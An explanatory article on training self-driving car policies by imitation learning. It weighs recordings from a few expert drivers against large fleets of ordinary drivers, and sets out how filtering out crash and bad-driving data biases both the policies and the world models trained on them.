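# Training self-driving cars on expert or ordinary drivers, and the bias from discarding crash data

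## How a car learns to drive from recordings of people

In imitation learning, a self-driving car's computer learns to drive from recordings of human drivers. It learns a policy, a rule that turns what the car senses into what the car does. Engineers record people driving and adjust the policy until it acts as those people did, instead of writing the rule by hand. An early example is ALVINN, a neural network built by Dean Pomerleau in 1989 that steered a vehicle on public roads. Recent systems use much larger networks and far more recorded driving.

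A policy of this kind depends on the driving it copies. Developers disagree about whether to record a few expert drivers, such as driving instructors or trained test drivers, or to collect fleet data, the recordings from a very large number of ordinary owners' cars. They also disagree about whether to delete crashes and bad driving before training or keep them for the policy to learn from.

### One recorded moment

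Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. It cuts a drive into single moments and trains the policy to predict, for each moment, what the driver did. Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, give a typical set-up. Each moment holds a camera image of 200 by 88 pixels, the car's speed, and a navigation command such as "turn right at the next intersection". It also holds two numbers for the driver's response, the steering angle *s* and the acceleration *a*, which is negative when the driver brakes. The network sees the image, speed and command and puts out its own two numbers, ŝ and â. The loss measures how far apart the two pairs are:

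loss = (ŝ − s)² + λ(â − a)²

The weight λ sets how much an error in braking or accelerating counts relative to an error in steering. Suppose a bus pulls out, and the driver steers by 0.10 and brakes at −0.60, on scales that run from −1 to 1. The network outputs 0.04 and −0.20. With λ = 1, the loss is 0.06² + 0.40², or about 0.164, and nearly all of it comes from braking too weakly. Training adds up the loss over all recorded moments and changes the network's weights, a little at a time, to reduce the sum.

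The bus affects this formula only through the driver's reaction to it. The formula penalizes braking 0.40 too weakly by the same amount on an empty road as behind the bus, and it has no term for whether the driver reacted well. Codevilla and colleagues explicitly assume that the recorded expert succeeds at the task, and that a controller that mimics the expert will therefore succeed too. The navigation command addresses another weakness. At a fork, some drivers go left and others right, and the camera image alone doesn't determine which way to steer. Pomerleau had already seen his network oscillate between the two directions.

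### Why small errors compound

In driving, unlike in ordinary prediction tasks, one mistake affects the next situation the policy has to handle. Suppose a car is in the centre of its lane and its policy steers very slightly less than the driver would have. A second later the car is a hand's breadth to the right. The camera image now differs a little from the recorded ones, because the recorded drivers kept to the centre, so the policy's prediction is a little worse. The next error is therefore likely to be larger and to push the car further out, to where no recorded driver ever was. This gap between the situations in the training data and those the policy gets itself into is called distribution shift. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, encountered this problem at the chip maker NVIDIA when they built DAVE-2, a network that steers from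 camera images. They write that a car trained only on recordings of normal human driving will slowly drift off the road.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out the classic bound on the damage, which goes back to earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. Let a drive last *T* decisions, let each decision cost between 0 and 1, and let the policy differ from the expert with average probability ε in the situations that the expert meets. If *J* is the total expected cost of a drive, then

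J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

Until the policy makes a mistake, it stays in the expert's situations, so the chance that it makes a first mistake somewhere in the drive is at most *T*ε. After that mistake, the policy could in the worst case incur the maximum penalty at every decision, for a total of at most *T*. Multiplying these two bounds gives *T*²ε, which explains the square.

If a car makes ten decisions a second with an error rate of one in 10,000, a one-minute drive has 600 decisions and an extra penalty of at most 36. Doubling the drive to two minutes quadruples the limit to 144. After about 17 minutes, the limit exceeds *T*, the number of decisions, and no longer rules anything out.

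Ross and colleagues also give conditions under which the cost grows only in proportion to time. If one wrong action followed by expert driving adds at most *u* to the cost, the total added cost is at most *uTε*. In the example, a driver who can bring the car back within two seconds keeps *u* near 20, which lowers the limit for the one-minute drive from 36 to 1.2. But *ε* is now the error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches, and that rate can be small only if the training data cover those situations.

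Quadratic growth in total error with the length of the drive is a worst case. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the error can grow linearly under plain behaviour cloning, without any extra expert help. This requires a loss based on the probability that the policy gave to the expert's action, an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, and a type of network that can represent that expert. For experts whose actions vary, the paper shows that quadratic growth is in general unavoidable. A pool of many drivers looks more like this second case, because they would handle the same scene in different ways.

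Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, are more pessimistic. For continuous actions, which include steering, they construct mathematical problems in which a smooth, simple policy accumulates error exponentially with time, even though disturbances in the system die away by themselves. They did not measure this on cars. They also prove that plain behaviour cloning avoids this exponential growth if the expert's recordings cover a wide enough range of situations, so the variety of the data matters as well as the quality of the driver.

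### Recovery data

The usual remedy is recovery data, recordings of a driver getting out of a dangerous or off-course situation. Good drivers produce few of these, so researchers create them deliberately. Bojarski and colleagues mounted two extra cameras beside the central one. The side cameras recorded the road as it would look from a car that had drifted, and the team paired those images with steering that would return the car to its proper position within two seconds. They also distorted the images to simulate additional shifts and rotations.

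Codevilla and colleagues found that three cameras did not make their policy robust enough, so they also disturbed the car's steering while a person drove. The software added a false steering signal that rose and fell in a triangle shape. In one recorded example, the car drifts to the right for about a second, the driver notices and corrects for a second and a half, and the car settles back. The training set includes the driver's correction but not the false signal, so the policy has an example of returning to the lane but none of leaving it. A later paper, *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, Santana and colleagues, 2019), used pushes of half a second to two seconds, with a 10% probability of one starting in each second of driving. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer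 and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why this works. Such noise pushes the expert in the directions where errors compound most easily, which perfect driving may never explore.

In another method, DAgger, the half-trained policy drives, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with what he or she would have done. Ross and colleagues tried it on a racing game whose track floats in space, so that a badly steered kart falls off. Adding more laps by the human expert did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, which added about 1,000 labelled moments per round, the kart stopped falling after 15 rounds. Their second game was a version of Super Mario, in which the expert, a planning program, always jumped well before an obstacle. A policy cloned from it often got stuck against an obstacle, because the expert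 had never been in that position.

However, recovering from one's own drift is a narrower skill than avoiding another car. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) trained two published driving networks, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, on 50 extra scenes of recovery from a disturbed path. In simulated encounters with a vehicle on a collision course, SparseDrive's crash rate fell from 28.0% to 23.8% and DiffusionDrive's from 37.5% to 34.7%. Both gains are small, and DiffusionDrive's is within the variation between training runs.

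### Copying actions and predicting outcomes

A policy maps a situation to an action. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) defines a world model as one that predicts how the environment evolves under candidate actions. A risk model predicts only the chance of a crash. When the bus pulls out, the policy outputs "brake at −0.60", while a world model can predict where the car will be in two seconds if it does not brake.

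When a developer deletes the crashes, the policy loses actions that nobody wants it to copy, along with whatever sensible driving came just before them. The deletion also removes the world model's examples of how an approach ends when the driver doesn't brake, so the model must predict those endings from approaches that ended well. Selection bias, the error that comes from keeping data that differ systematically from the data dropped, can therefore do the most harm in the world model.

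Driving systems often combine a policy with a world model. MILE, the system in *Model-Based Imitation Learning for Urban Driving* (2022), learns both together from expert recordings alone. Recorded driving contains so few safety-critical moments that a cloned policy has trouble learning to recover from mistakes. *Learning to drive from a world on rails* (2021) therefore trains a world model on driving logs, uses it to predict where each possible action would have led, and trains a policy on the scores of those actions. The method assumes that other traffic would have moved as it did in the recording, whatever the car did.

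*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) trains driving policies in a world model, a simulator made from human driving data, so that they learn from the consequences of their own steering. The resulting policies run in driver-assistance products. If a world model wrongly predicts which situations are dangerous, any policy trained in it can learn the error, even if the policy never copied a bad driver.

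### Closed-loop tests

There are two common ways to test a policy. In the cheaper one, the policy proposes a path at each moment of a recorded drive, and the tester measures the distance between that path and the one the human took. The policy then sees the next recorded moment regardless of what it proposed, so errors cannot compound. In the other, a closed-loop test, the policy's own actions determine what it faces next, either on the road or in a simulator.

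Bojarski and colleagues built an early simulator of this kind from ordinary video. After each steering command, it redrew the next frame to show what the camera would have seen from the car's new position. Whenever the car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator put it back and counted six seconds against the policy, the assumed time for a human to take over. Ten such interventions in 600 seconds give a score of 90% autonomy. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the real car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns.

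Good results on recordings do not guarantee good driving, as Codevilla, Santana and colleagues point out in their 2019 paper. SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive have collision rates below 0.1% when tested against recorded drives in the public nuScenes dataset, but Seyam and colleagues report crash rates of 28.0% and 37.5% for the same two networks in a closed-loop simulator. The simulator also uses much harder scenes, with oncoming, stationary and crossing vehicles, so closed-loop testing accounts for only part of the difference.

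Closed-loop tests can also guide the choice of training data. In *CW-ERM*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a policy on 180 hours of urban driving and let it drive the same scenes in simulation. They then trained a new policy that more often saw the scenes in which the first had collided. When they targeted front collisions, these occurred in 9 test scenes, compared with 14 for the best ordinary baseline. When they targeted side collisions, the count was 47, compared with 55. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the evidence is suggestive at best. The other cars in the simulator also replay their recorded paths without reacting, which produces some rear-end collisions that a real driver behind would have avoided.

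### How rare the dangerous moments are

The best primary figure for how rarely difficult scenes occur comes from the robotaxi company Waymo. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of its driving logs for "long-tail scenarios", which are rare and challenging scenes such as a vehicle cutting in or furniture lying in the road. An automatic search kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers accepted about 30% of what it found, leaving 0.03%, or roughly one mile in 3,000. The figure depends on Waymo's search rules, and it includes many scenes that a car can pass without any conflict. Near misses are presumably rarer than these scenes, and crashes rarer still.

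Seyam and colleagues cite the 0.03% as a share of driving time, but Xu and colleagues measured it as a share of miles. The two shares are equal only if cars drive through difficult scenes at their average speed. In slow scenes, such as a crowded crossing, the share of time would be higher. If the speeds are equal, 0.03% is about one second per hour. The 72 hours that Bojarski and colleagues had collected by March 2016 would then include about 78 seconds of difficult driving, and Kumar and colleagues' 180 hours a little over three minutes. Because the training loss counts every moment equally, those seconds contribute almost nothing to it compared with the hours of uneventful driving.

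Every developer therefore has to choose, before training starts, whose driving to record and which recordings to keep. Bojarski and colleagues at NVIDIA asked their drivers to stay fully attentive but otherwise drive as usual, and kept only the recordings of lane keeping. In 2019, Codevilla, Santana and colleagues recorded a program that had complete information about its simulated town, followed the traffic rules and hit nothing. They cut more than 400 hours of recordings to 100 by removing simulation failures, duplicates and edge cases. For human driving, a driver filter keeps or drops all of a person's recordings based on how that person drives. A clip filter keeps or drops each recording based on how well the driver handled the situation. An outcome filter drops a recording because it ended in a crash, however well or badly the person drove before it.

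## The case for learning from a few expert drivers

A developer who records only driving instructors or trained test drivers applies a driver filter before recording anything. Supporters of expert data want to control the quality of the driving this way because behaviour cloning does not check whether the driver reacted well.

### Why a better driver should make a better policy

A policy copies its drivers' faults along with their skill. With a squared loss, the best prediction for a situation is the average of what the recorded drivers did in it. Suppose that when the bus pulls out, attentive drivers brake at −0.60 and distracted drivers at −0.20. If a quarter of the recordings come from distracted drivers, the policy learns to brake at 0.75 × (−0.60) + 0.25 × (−0.20), or −0.50. Ten times as many recordings from the same mix of drivers would only bring its braking closer to −0.50. To get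 −0.60, the developer has to change the mix or train the policy with information about which recordings are reliable.

Averaging does more harm when drivers solve the same problem in different ways. When a parked van blocks the lane and an oncoming car is approaching, one driver waits, while another pulls out briskly and passes the van in time. Both can be safe, but their average is to creep into the oncoming lane. Networks that predict the probability of each action, instead of a single number, avoid this failure, but they still learn to reproduce each kind of driving, including bad driving, about as often as it occurs in the data.

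Training on consistent drivers also takes fewer recordings. If braking in one scene has a standard deviation of σ, the average of *n* independent recordings has a standard error of σ/√*n*. For a mixed pool of drivers with σ = 0.20, it takes 1,600 recordings to bring that error down to 0.005. For a driver with σ = 0.05, it takes 100. Foster and colleagues' theoretical guarantee of slow error growth also depends on consistency, because it requires an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. But a mediocre driver can be as consistent as a good one, so this part of the argument favours having few drivers without showing that they need to be skilled.

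Data from hired drivers is also better labeled. The developer knows who was driving, what instructions that person had, and how the sensors were mounted and calibrated. Companies that record their customers, such as Tesla and Li Auto, have to work out who drives well from the recordings.

### The Learning to Drive dataset

Driving schools already put a skilled driver and an unskilled one in the same car, with a fixed list of tasks. On March 11, 2025, Yaak, which equips such cars with cameras and computers, and the AI platform Hugging Face announced Learning to Drive (L2D), a dataset built on this arrangement. According to Yaak's *LeRobot goes to driving school*, the recordings come from 60 Kia e-Niro electric cars that driving schools in 30 German cities operated over three years.

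All the cars carry the same equipment. Six cameras cover the full circle around the car, and the system also records position, speed, steering angle, accelerator, brake, gear and turn signal. Yaak aligns these data in time and stores them ten times a second. Software adds a plain-language instruction to each short recording, or episode, such as "take the third exit from the roundabout". It generates these instructions by matching the car's GPS track to a map and passing the result to a language model.

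Yaak sorts the recordings into an expert group and a student group. The experts are instructors who have spent at least 10,000 hours teaching learners, and the students are learners with between 10 and 50 hours of driving. Both groups cover every task that the German driving test requires, from motorway lane changes to level crossings, and the learners drove in the same places as the instructors. Similar situations have the same task code in both groups, so a researcher can compare how an instructor and a learner handled a right-before-left junction.

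Yaak defines driving quality much more loosely than it defines the groups. It says the expert recordings "have zero driving mistakes" and treats them as optimal, but it describes no check of the instructors' driving that would support this. It says the learners' driving has "known sub-optimality", such as steering jerkily to avoid an oncoming truck. Yaak planned to include written explanations of the learners' mistakes in later releases.

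L2D was planned to be far larger than other public driving datasets. Hugging Face's *LeRobot goes to driving school*, the partner's version of the announcement, lists one million episodes totaling more than 5,000 hours and 90 terabytes, or about 18 seconds per episode. The same table lists 5.5 hours for nuScenes and 11.3 for Waymo's public data. The dataset was to grow over five releases, from 100 episodes in March 2025 to the full million in July.

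It is doubtful whether the full version was ever released. At ten samples a second, 5,000 hours would fill 180 million rows, but the dataset's page still listed its size as 10 to 100 million rows in May 2026, when one of its maintainers, sandhawalia, posted a small repair, *data parquet fix*. If each row is one moment, the public part holds at most about 2,800 hours. The amount of distinct driving may be smaller still. An outside developer warns in TanitAD's *TanitDataSet-C* that L2D's episodes overlap, so about half of the material appears twice. Splitting such data at random would mean testing a policy partly on moments also used to train it. The developer had not yet converted L2D for its own use, so this warning needs checking.

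L2D is nonetheless close to an ideal experiment on the value of expert drivers, because the car, sensors, places and tasks are the same in both groups. A researcher could train identical networks on equal hours of instructor and learner driving, then compare them in a closed-loop test. Yaak offered to run submitted models on its own cars, with a safety driver, from the summer of 2025. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, so for this dataset only the general argument supports the claim that a policy learns better from instructors than from learner drivers.

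### What learners' mistakes are for

Yaak wants to use the learners' mistakes to teach a model the difference between good and bad driving, not to have its policy copy the learners. Its 2023 post *Next action prediction with GPTs* describes the method for SafetyAI, a model that predicts the next camera images and control movements.

Yaak first trains SafetyAI on recordings that instructors make of their own driving on complex routes where learners often go wrong. The model receives three seconds of driving and learns to predict what comes next. Yaak then trains a separate rating model on learners' lessons, using the mistakes that instructors logged and the marks they gave. Finally, it adjusts SafetyAI towards actions that the rating model scores highly, so learners' mistakes become examples of what to avoid. Chatbot developers use the same method when they tune a model on people's ratings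 of its answers.

The post also describes a problem that using good drivers does not solve. An expert who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago. A model that receives the driver's recent actions as input can therefore predict braking from earlier braking and ignore the red light that caused it. Such a model scores well on recordings but never starts to brake by itself. Yaak hid the actions that revealed the braking from the input during training, so that the model had to rely on the images. The post includes videos in which the altered model predicts braking early, but no error rates or closed-loop results.

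The first version's training set was modest, at 300 hours of expert driving, according to Yaak's *Grounding safety in data with SafetyAI*. According to Yaak's *In Safe Hands*, the company could collect more than 100,000 hours a year with just over 50 cars. That would be about 2,000 hours per car, roughly a full-time working year, though most of it would presumably be lessons rather than expert driving.

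### Hired drivers in other datasets

Most research on learned driving relies on people who drive for a living, although few papers emphasize this. In *The Case for Negative Data*, Patrikar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) describe the usual practice as having expert human drivers take sensor-equipped cars through a variety of situations. Several of these researchers work at NVIDIA, which develops driving systems. They note as a drawback that the recordings show what to imitate but do not directly show what to avoid.

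Papers often name the fleet but not the drivers. *Urban Driver* (2021) trained its policy on 100 hours from a dataset that the ride-hailing company Lyft recorded with autonomous vehicles on an urban route in Palo Alto, and it describes the traffic but not who was at the wheel. Some datasets from such fleets also mix human and software driving without marking which is which, so a policy trained on them may be copying an older computer program. In these cases the developer has paid for a professional driver but lost the main benefit, knowing whose driving the policy learns.

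Newer projects track which driver produced each recording. *Person2Drive*, a benchmark for the 2026 European Conference on Computer Vision, stores recordings of people in the CARLA driving simulator separately for each anonymous driver. It is meant for imitating personal driving styles, but separating the data this way would also let a researcher train only on the safest drivers.

Expert recordings are expensive because a teacher or co-driver has to sit in the car, a point that *Automated Data Curation Using GPS & NLP to Generate Instruction-Action Pairs* (2025) makes about L2D. The paper instead pairs driving video with the spoken commands of a navigation app, so in principle any car with a camera and such an app could supply the data.

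### What makes a driver an expert

Yaak argues for learning from driving instructors because of their training and daily work. German instructors train for 18 months, in subjects that include the physics of driving, dangerous local routes and the weaknesses of driver-assistance systems. They then spend years spotting other people's mistakes. This experience makes them well qualified to rate recordings, but it is weaker evidence that their own driving is the best to copy. Yaak gives no figures on how often instructors crash.

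Road-safety research gives reason to distinguish skill at controlling a car from the choices a driver makes. In 1974, Williams and O'Neill compared the ordinary road records of licensed American race drivers with those of other drivers of the same age and sex. The race drivers had more crashes and more speeding violations. They surely controlled a car better than the comparison group, so their choices on the road, such as how fast to go, must have outweighed their skill. The study cannot show whether racing changed how they drove or whether the kind of person who takes up racing already drives that way. This hardly matters to a developer hiring drivers, because the policy would copy their choices either way.

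Further training after the driving test has little measurable effect on crashes. In 2005, Ker and colleagues pooled randomised trials of driver education for licence holders. In the 15 trials that measured crashes, trained drivers' risk of crashing was 0.98 times that of untrained drivers (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.01). Most of the courses were remedial classes for people with poor records, so we can infer little from the result about an 18-month professional course, though it does show that a certificate is poor evidence of a lower crash rate.

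Experience makes drivers safer, especially at first. Mayhew, Simpson and Pak followed new drivers in Nova Scotia, Canada, and reported in 2003 that their crash rate fell by 41% over the first seven months of driving alone, too fast for ageing to explain much of the fall. The finding supports Yaak's separation of instructors from learners, but most ordinary car owners passed this stage long ago, so instructors may have a much smaller advantage over them than over a learner with 20 hours of practice.

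Crash risk also varies a great deal between people with similar experience. Guo and Fang (2013) analysed the 100-Car study, which put cameras and sensors in the cars of volunteers around Washington for about a year. They sorted the drivers by their rate of crashes and near misses, that is, conflicts that almost became crashes:

| Group | Share of drivers | Crashes and near misses per 1,000 miles |
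|---|---|---|
| High risk | about 6% | 3.95 |
| Moderate risk | about 12% | 1.75 |
| Low risk | about 82% | 0.39 |

The rate in the high-risk group is ten times that in the low-risk group. If everyone had driven the same distance, the worst 6% of drivers would account for about 31% of the events, and the two riskier groups together for about 58%. These figures somewhat overstate the lasting differences between drivers, because the researchers formed the groups from the same events they then counted, and some drivers were merely unlucky that year. Even so, most drivers were in the low-risk group, so a developer could remove much of the dangerous driving from its training data by dropping a small minority of drivers, without hiring experts.

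Crash records alone are a poor way to find the best drivers. Suppose a typical driver crashes once in 20 years, and crashes occur at random. The chance of three years without a crash is *e*^(−0.15), or 86%. For a driver with twice the risk, it is 74%. If an employer starts with equal numbers of both and hires only those with three clean years, only 54% of those hired will be the safer kind. A driver with ten times the typical risk has a 22% chance of a clean record, so the check is much better at removing the worst drivers than at picking out the best. To rank the rest, a developer needs to measure something more frequent than crashes, such as hard braking or close following.

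### Experts seldom get into trouble

The main objection to expert data follows from distribution shift. A careful driver slows down before junctions, leaves a gap and sees the bus early, so the recordings almost never show an escape from a dangerous position. The trained policy drives worse than the expert and will get into such positions, where it has no example to copy. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) describes the range of situations in the demonstrations as the fundamental limit on behaviour cloning. By that standard, the expert's skill is also a drawback, because better drivers record a narrower range of situations.

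Sending instructors to difficult routes, as Yaak does, gives the policy more examples of hard junctions, but a good instructor will approach each one at the right speed and in the right lane. The recordings would still not show how a skilled driver corrects an approach that is too fast.

Defenders of expert data reply that researchers can deliberately put an expert in difficult situations. Codevilla and colleagues did this by disturbing the steering and recording how the driver corrected the car's course. An expert can also correct a learned policy as it drives. *RoG-DAgger* (2026), a variant of DAgger, starts with a policy already trained on expert demonstrations. An expert takes over when the policy's plan looks dangerous, and the method collects training data around these takeovers rather than continuously.

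A driving lesson works in a similar way, with a human learner in place of the policy. In Yaak's cars, the instructor has a second set of pedals and can brake or accelerate when the learner does something unsafe. Yaak's *A novel test for autonomy* (2023) counts each such intervention as a severe incident and reports that 38.1% of all reported incidents were severe. In 2021, when the project had one instructor in one city, it recorded 893 incidents over 4,839 kilometres. Of these, 342 were severe, or about one intervention every 14 kilometres. Few other sources of real driving can show a skilled person's response to developing, unstaged danger so often.

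L2D files each recording under the person operating the car, so an episode in the student group can presumably contain a learner's mistake followed by an instructor's braking. Dropping all the learners' recordings, as a strict driver filter would, also discards the instructors' corrections, while keeping the recordings whole trains the policy on the mistakes too. The sensible approach is to split the episode when the instructor steps in, using the part before as a negative example and the part after as recovery data.

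Even then, the rescue may not be good driving. Yaak's *In Safe Hands* describes a learner who overlooked a right-of-way sign. The instructor slammed on the brakes, and the rear camera recorded a near collision with the car behind. Pedal data also doesn't show how the instructor would have steered, which matters when braking alone is not enough.

Human learners also make different mistakes from a neural network. A learner stalls, misses a sign or drifts towards an oncoming truck out of nervousness, while a policy may drift because the light is unusual or because it has learned a shortcut. Lessons therefore supply recoveries from human errors, but a developer would still need human takeovers from the policy to cover its errors. Yaak, which now also equips forklifts and pallet jacks, has since moved some way in this direction. In *Pair. Learn. Autonomy*, it counts "every recovered failure" as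 training material alongside every success.

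## The case for learning from many ordinary drivers

Carmakers can record their customers' driving cheaply, because the cars already have cameras and a data connection. Supporters of this approach argue that only data from a large fleet contains enough rare events, and that with so many drivers a developer can average out or discard individual mistakes. Tesla has reasoned this way since at least October 2015. In Fortune's *How Tesla Autopilot Learns* (2015), Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, calls each driver using Autopilot an "expert trainer", although these drivers were ordinary customers who were not chosen for their skill.

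### Rare events need very large samples

Suppose one kind of emergency, such as a car ahead spinning into a barrier, happens once in 100,000 hours of driving. If these events occur at random, the chance of recording at least one in *N* hours is 1 − *e*^(−*N*/100,000). L2D's planned size is 5,000 hours, which gives a chance of about 5%. Collecting 1,000 examples would take about 100 million hours.

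Only a large fleet can supply that much driving. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy (2025), says in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* that the company has 500 years of driving available to it. An online summary of his slides, captaincaptain's *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, gives this as the daily amount. That is about 4.4 million hours a day, enough for 44 of these emergencies daily and 1,000 in just over three weeks. The figure is Tesla's own and covers what its cars drive, not what it trains on. Elluswamy says it is more than Tesla could ever store.

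The cars therefore need triggers, automatic tests that decide which moments to save. Suppose a trigger catches all 44 emergencies but also fires by mistake once every 100 hours. It would return about 44,000 useless clips a day, or 1,000 for each useful one, so the main difficulty for a large fleet would be finding rare events rather than recording them.

Ordinary drivers also get into trouble more often than careful experts do. Among hundreds of thousands of people, some follow too closely or misjudge a bend, and most recover. A fleet records these recoveries without anyone disturbing the steering or putting a learner at the wheel. Elluswamy adds that his team could not easily stage the scenes its triggers capture, because every vehicle would have to be in the right place at the right speed.

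Customers also drive on far more kinds of road than a hired team can visit. Elluswamy (2026), in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, says that Tesla used no Chinese data for the first software it shipped to China, and shows customers' videos of the software driving on narrow mountain roads. If this is right, training on varied driving in some countries can prepare a policy for roads in another, and developers would have less need to record every kind of road. But Tesla chose the videos and gave no failure rate.

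According to Teslarati, Elluswamy also believes that a network trained on human driving learns values that are hard to write down as rules. For example, when a deep puddle blocks the lane and the oncoming lane is clear, most people steer around the puddle, but a programmer would struggle to specify how deep it must be to justify crossing the line. This is a good reason to learn from people instead of writing rules, but it doesn't favor ordinary drivers over experts, since a driving instructor would steer around the puddle too. Ordinary drivers have an advantage only where tastes differ, for instance over how early to brake, because a large pool of them better represents what passengers are used to.

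Some research supports training on more data. *DriveVLA-W0* (Li et al., 2026) reports that the gains from its training method grew faster as the researchers added data from a large in-house collection.

### When averaging works and when it fails

Averaging over many drivers removes errors that differ from person to person. Suppose each driver's braking differs from the ideal by a shared error *b* plus a personal error with a standard deviation of σ. If the personal errors are independent and average zero, the expected squared error of the mean over *n* drivers is

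*b*² + σ²/*n*

With σ = 0.20 and 10,000 drivers, personal errors contribute only about 0.002 to the typical error of the average. But if drivers as a group brake 0.10 too weakly, the average stays 0.10 too weak no matter how many drivers the developer records.

Averaging also fails when there are two good answers, as with the parked van. Suppose a box lies in the middle of a wide, empty road. Half the drivers pass it on the left, steering at −0.30, and half on the right, at 0.30. A network trained on squared error to give a single number faces these losses:

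| Network's steering | Loss against drivers who went left | Loss against drivers who went right | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 (left) | 0 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 0 (straight ahead) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.30 (right) | 0.36 | 0 | 0.18 |

The only action that hits the box has the lowest loss, and more data would only bring the network's output closer to that action. A navigation command can't help because it specifies which road to take, not which side of a box to pass.

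Newer planners avoid this by proposing several complete paths and choosing one, so the car passes the box on one side or the other. *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (Sonmez, Krasowski and Arcak, 2025) uses one of these planners, a network called PLUTO, which gives each path a confidence score. A separate program then simulates the paths, checks them for comfort, compliance with traffic rules and time to collision, and combines the results with the network's scores to choose one.

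Choosing the path that most drivers would take removes rare mistakes but keeps common ones. If most drivers roll through stop signs, the policy will too. According to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v12 shifts away from 'rules-based' approach*, a US safety agency was studying in 2023 whether self-driving cars should be allowed to copy such habits.

A developer can also grade the recordings and drop the bad ones. Suppose 10% of clips show bad driving, and reviewers catch 90% of them but wrongly reject 5% of the good clips. The share of bad clips then falls from 10% to about 1.2%. A fleet would still have plenty of good clips, but a project with 300 hours of recordings might not. Grading also removes only the faults that reviewers recognise and care about.

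### How Tesla graded its owners' clips

Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography *Elon Musk*, in a passage quoted by the blogger Philip Greenspun, describes how Tesla trained a driving network on recordings of its customers' driving. The network was for Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance system. Isaacson asks whether a network that copies customers would only be as good as the average driver. Dhaval Shroff, a Tesla engineer, says it would not, because the company uses only recordings in which the person handled the situation well. Reviewers, many of them in Buffalo, New York, graded the videos. Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do", and Tesla trained the network on the videos that met this standard.

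This is a clip filter, but "five-star" is a vague standard. Passengers give high ratings for smooth, courteous trips, while an emergency stop that saves a pedestrian may throw the passengers against their seat belts. Isaacson does not explain how reviewers graded such stops. If they marked them down for harshness, they removed some of the most useful recovery data along with the bad driving.

Accounts also differ on the amount of data. The book, as Greenspun quotes it, says the project had analysed 10 million *frames* of customers' video by early 2023. Teslarati, reporting on a preview that Isaacson wrote for CNBC, gives 10 million *clips*. CleanTechnica's *How Tesla's Autopilot Team Refines an Unfathomable Amount of Data* (2021) says a Tesla clip lasted 45 seconds to a minute. At that length, 10 million clips come to between 125,000 and 167,000 hours. Ten million consecutive frames from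 one camera, at the 36 frames a second that captaincaptain lists, come to about 77 hours.

The book says "frames", but without a figure from Tesla itself, it probably means "clips", which better fits another passage. There, the team found that the network did not work well until it had trained on at least a million clips, and became really good after one and a half million. Seventy-seven hours would be only about 5,000 clips. The two statements are compatible if Tesla took just a few frames from each clip, but the book does not mention this.

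The threshold of a million clips is the most concrete public claim that a large amount of driving data helps. At 45 to 60 seconds each, a million clips would be about 12,500 to 16,700 hours, at least two and a half times the planned size of L2D. But the claim comes from an internal meeting, without a test or a definition of "work well". It also concerns clips that Tesla had already selected, so a company could need a very large fleet to find a million good clips and still have little use for the rest of the fleet's driving.

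Reviewers grading drivers at this scale would need 60 to 80 working years to watch 10 million such clips once. CleanTechnica reports that in 2021 Elluswamy already had more data than his human labellers could handle, and was building a system to label clips automatically. That system labelled the contents of a scene, but Tesla has not said publicly whether it also automated the grading of drivers.

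### What Tesla has said since

In his 2025 talk, Elluswamy describes three kinds of trigger: explicit rules, small networks that detect particular scenes, and a constant comparison of the driving network's predictions with what happened. The comparison finds situations that the network doesn't yet predict well. But a mismatch can mean that the driver either knew better or made a mistake, so someone or something still has to judge the driving. Elluswamy says that Tesla selects for quality as well as rarity, but he doesn't explain how or mention the five-star standard.

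In 2026 he is more direct, saying that the worst human drivers "do horrible things for no good reason, maybe for fun". Tesla therefore doesn't argue that ordinary drivers are good enough to copy without selection.

Elluswamy also warns against relying on tests that use recordings, so Tesla tests its policy in a world model, which generates video for all eight cameras in response to the policy's steering and braking. The policy can also practise there. He said in 2025 that "any kind of driving is good enough" for this model, because it has to reproduce unusual situations. In 2026 he said that Tesla can train the policy and the world model on the same data. If Tesla used only highly graded clips for both, the world model would miss much of the bad driving he considers useful for it. He does not say whether Tesla selects clips separately for each.

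Elluswamy's main evidence for the value of fleet data is a video in which a car ahead loses control on a highway. FSD brakes at about 4 metres per second squared before the other car hits the barrier and bounces back. He attributes the early braking to the large number of rare cases in training. The video shows that the system can react early, but not how often it does or whether a network trained on less data would have reacted later.

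### What former labellers describe

Reuters (2026) interviewed nine former Tesla labellers and a former self-driving engineer in May 2026, and Senator Markey's office (2026) repeated the labellers' accounts in a letter to the US road-safety regulator. The labellers worked on footage from cars using FSD, marked good and bad driving, and passed problems on to engineers. Many of their clips showed the software's own mistakes, whereas the reviewers Isaacson describes graded human driving.

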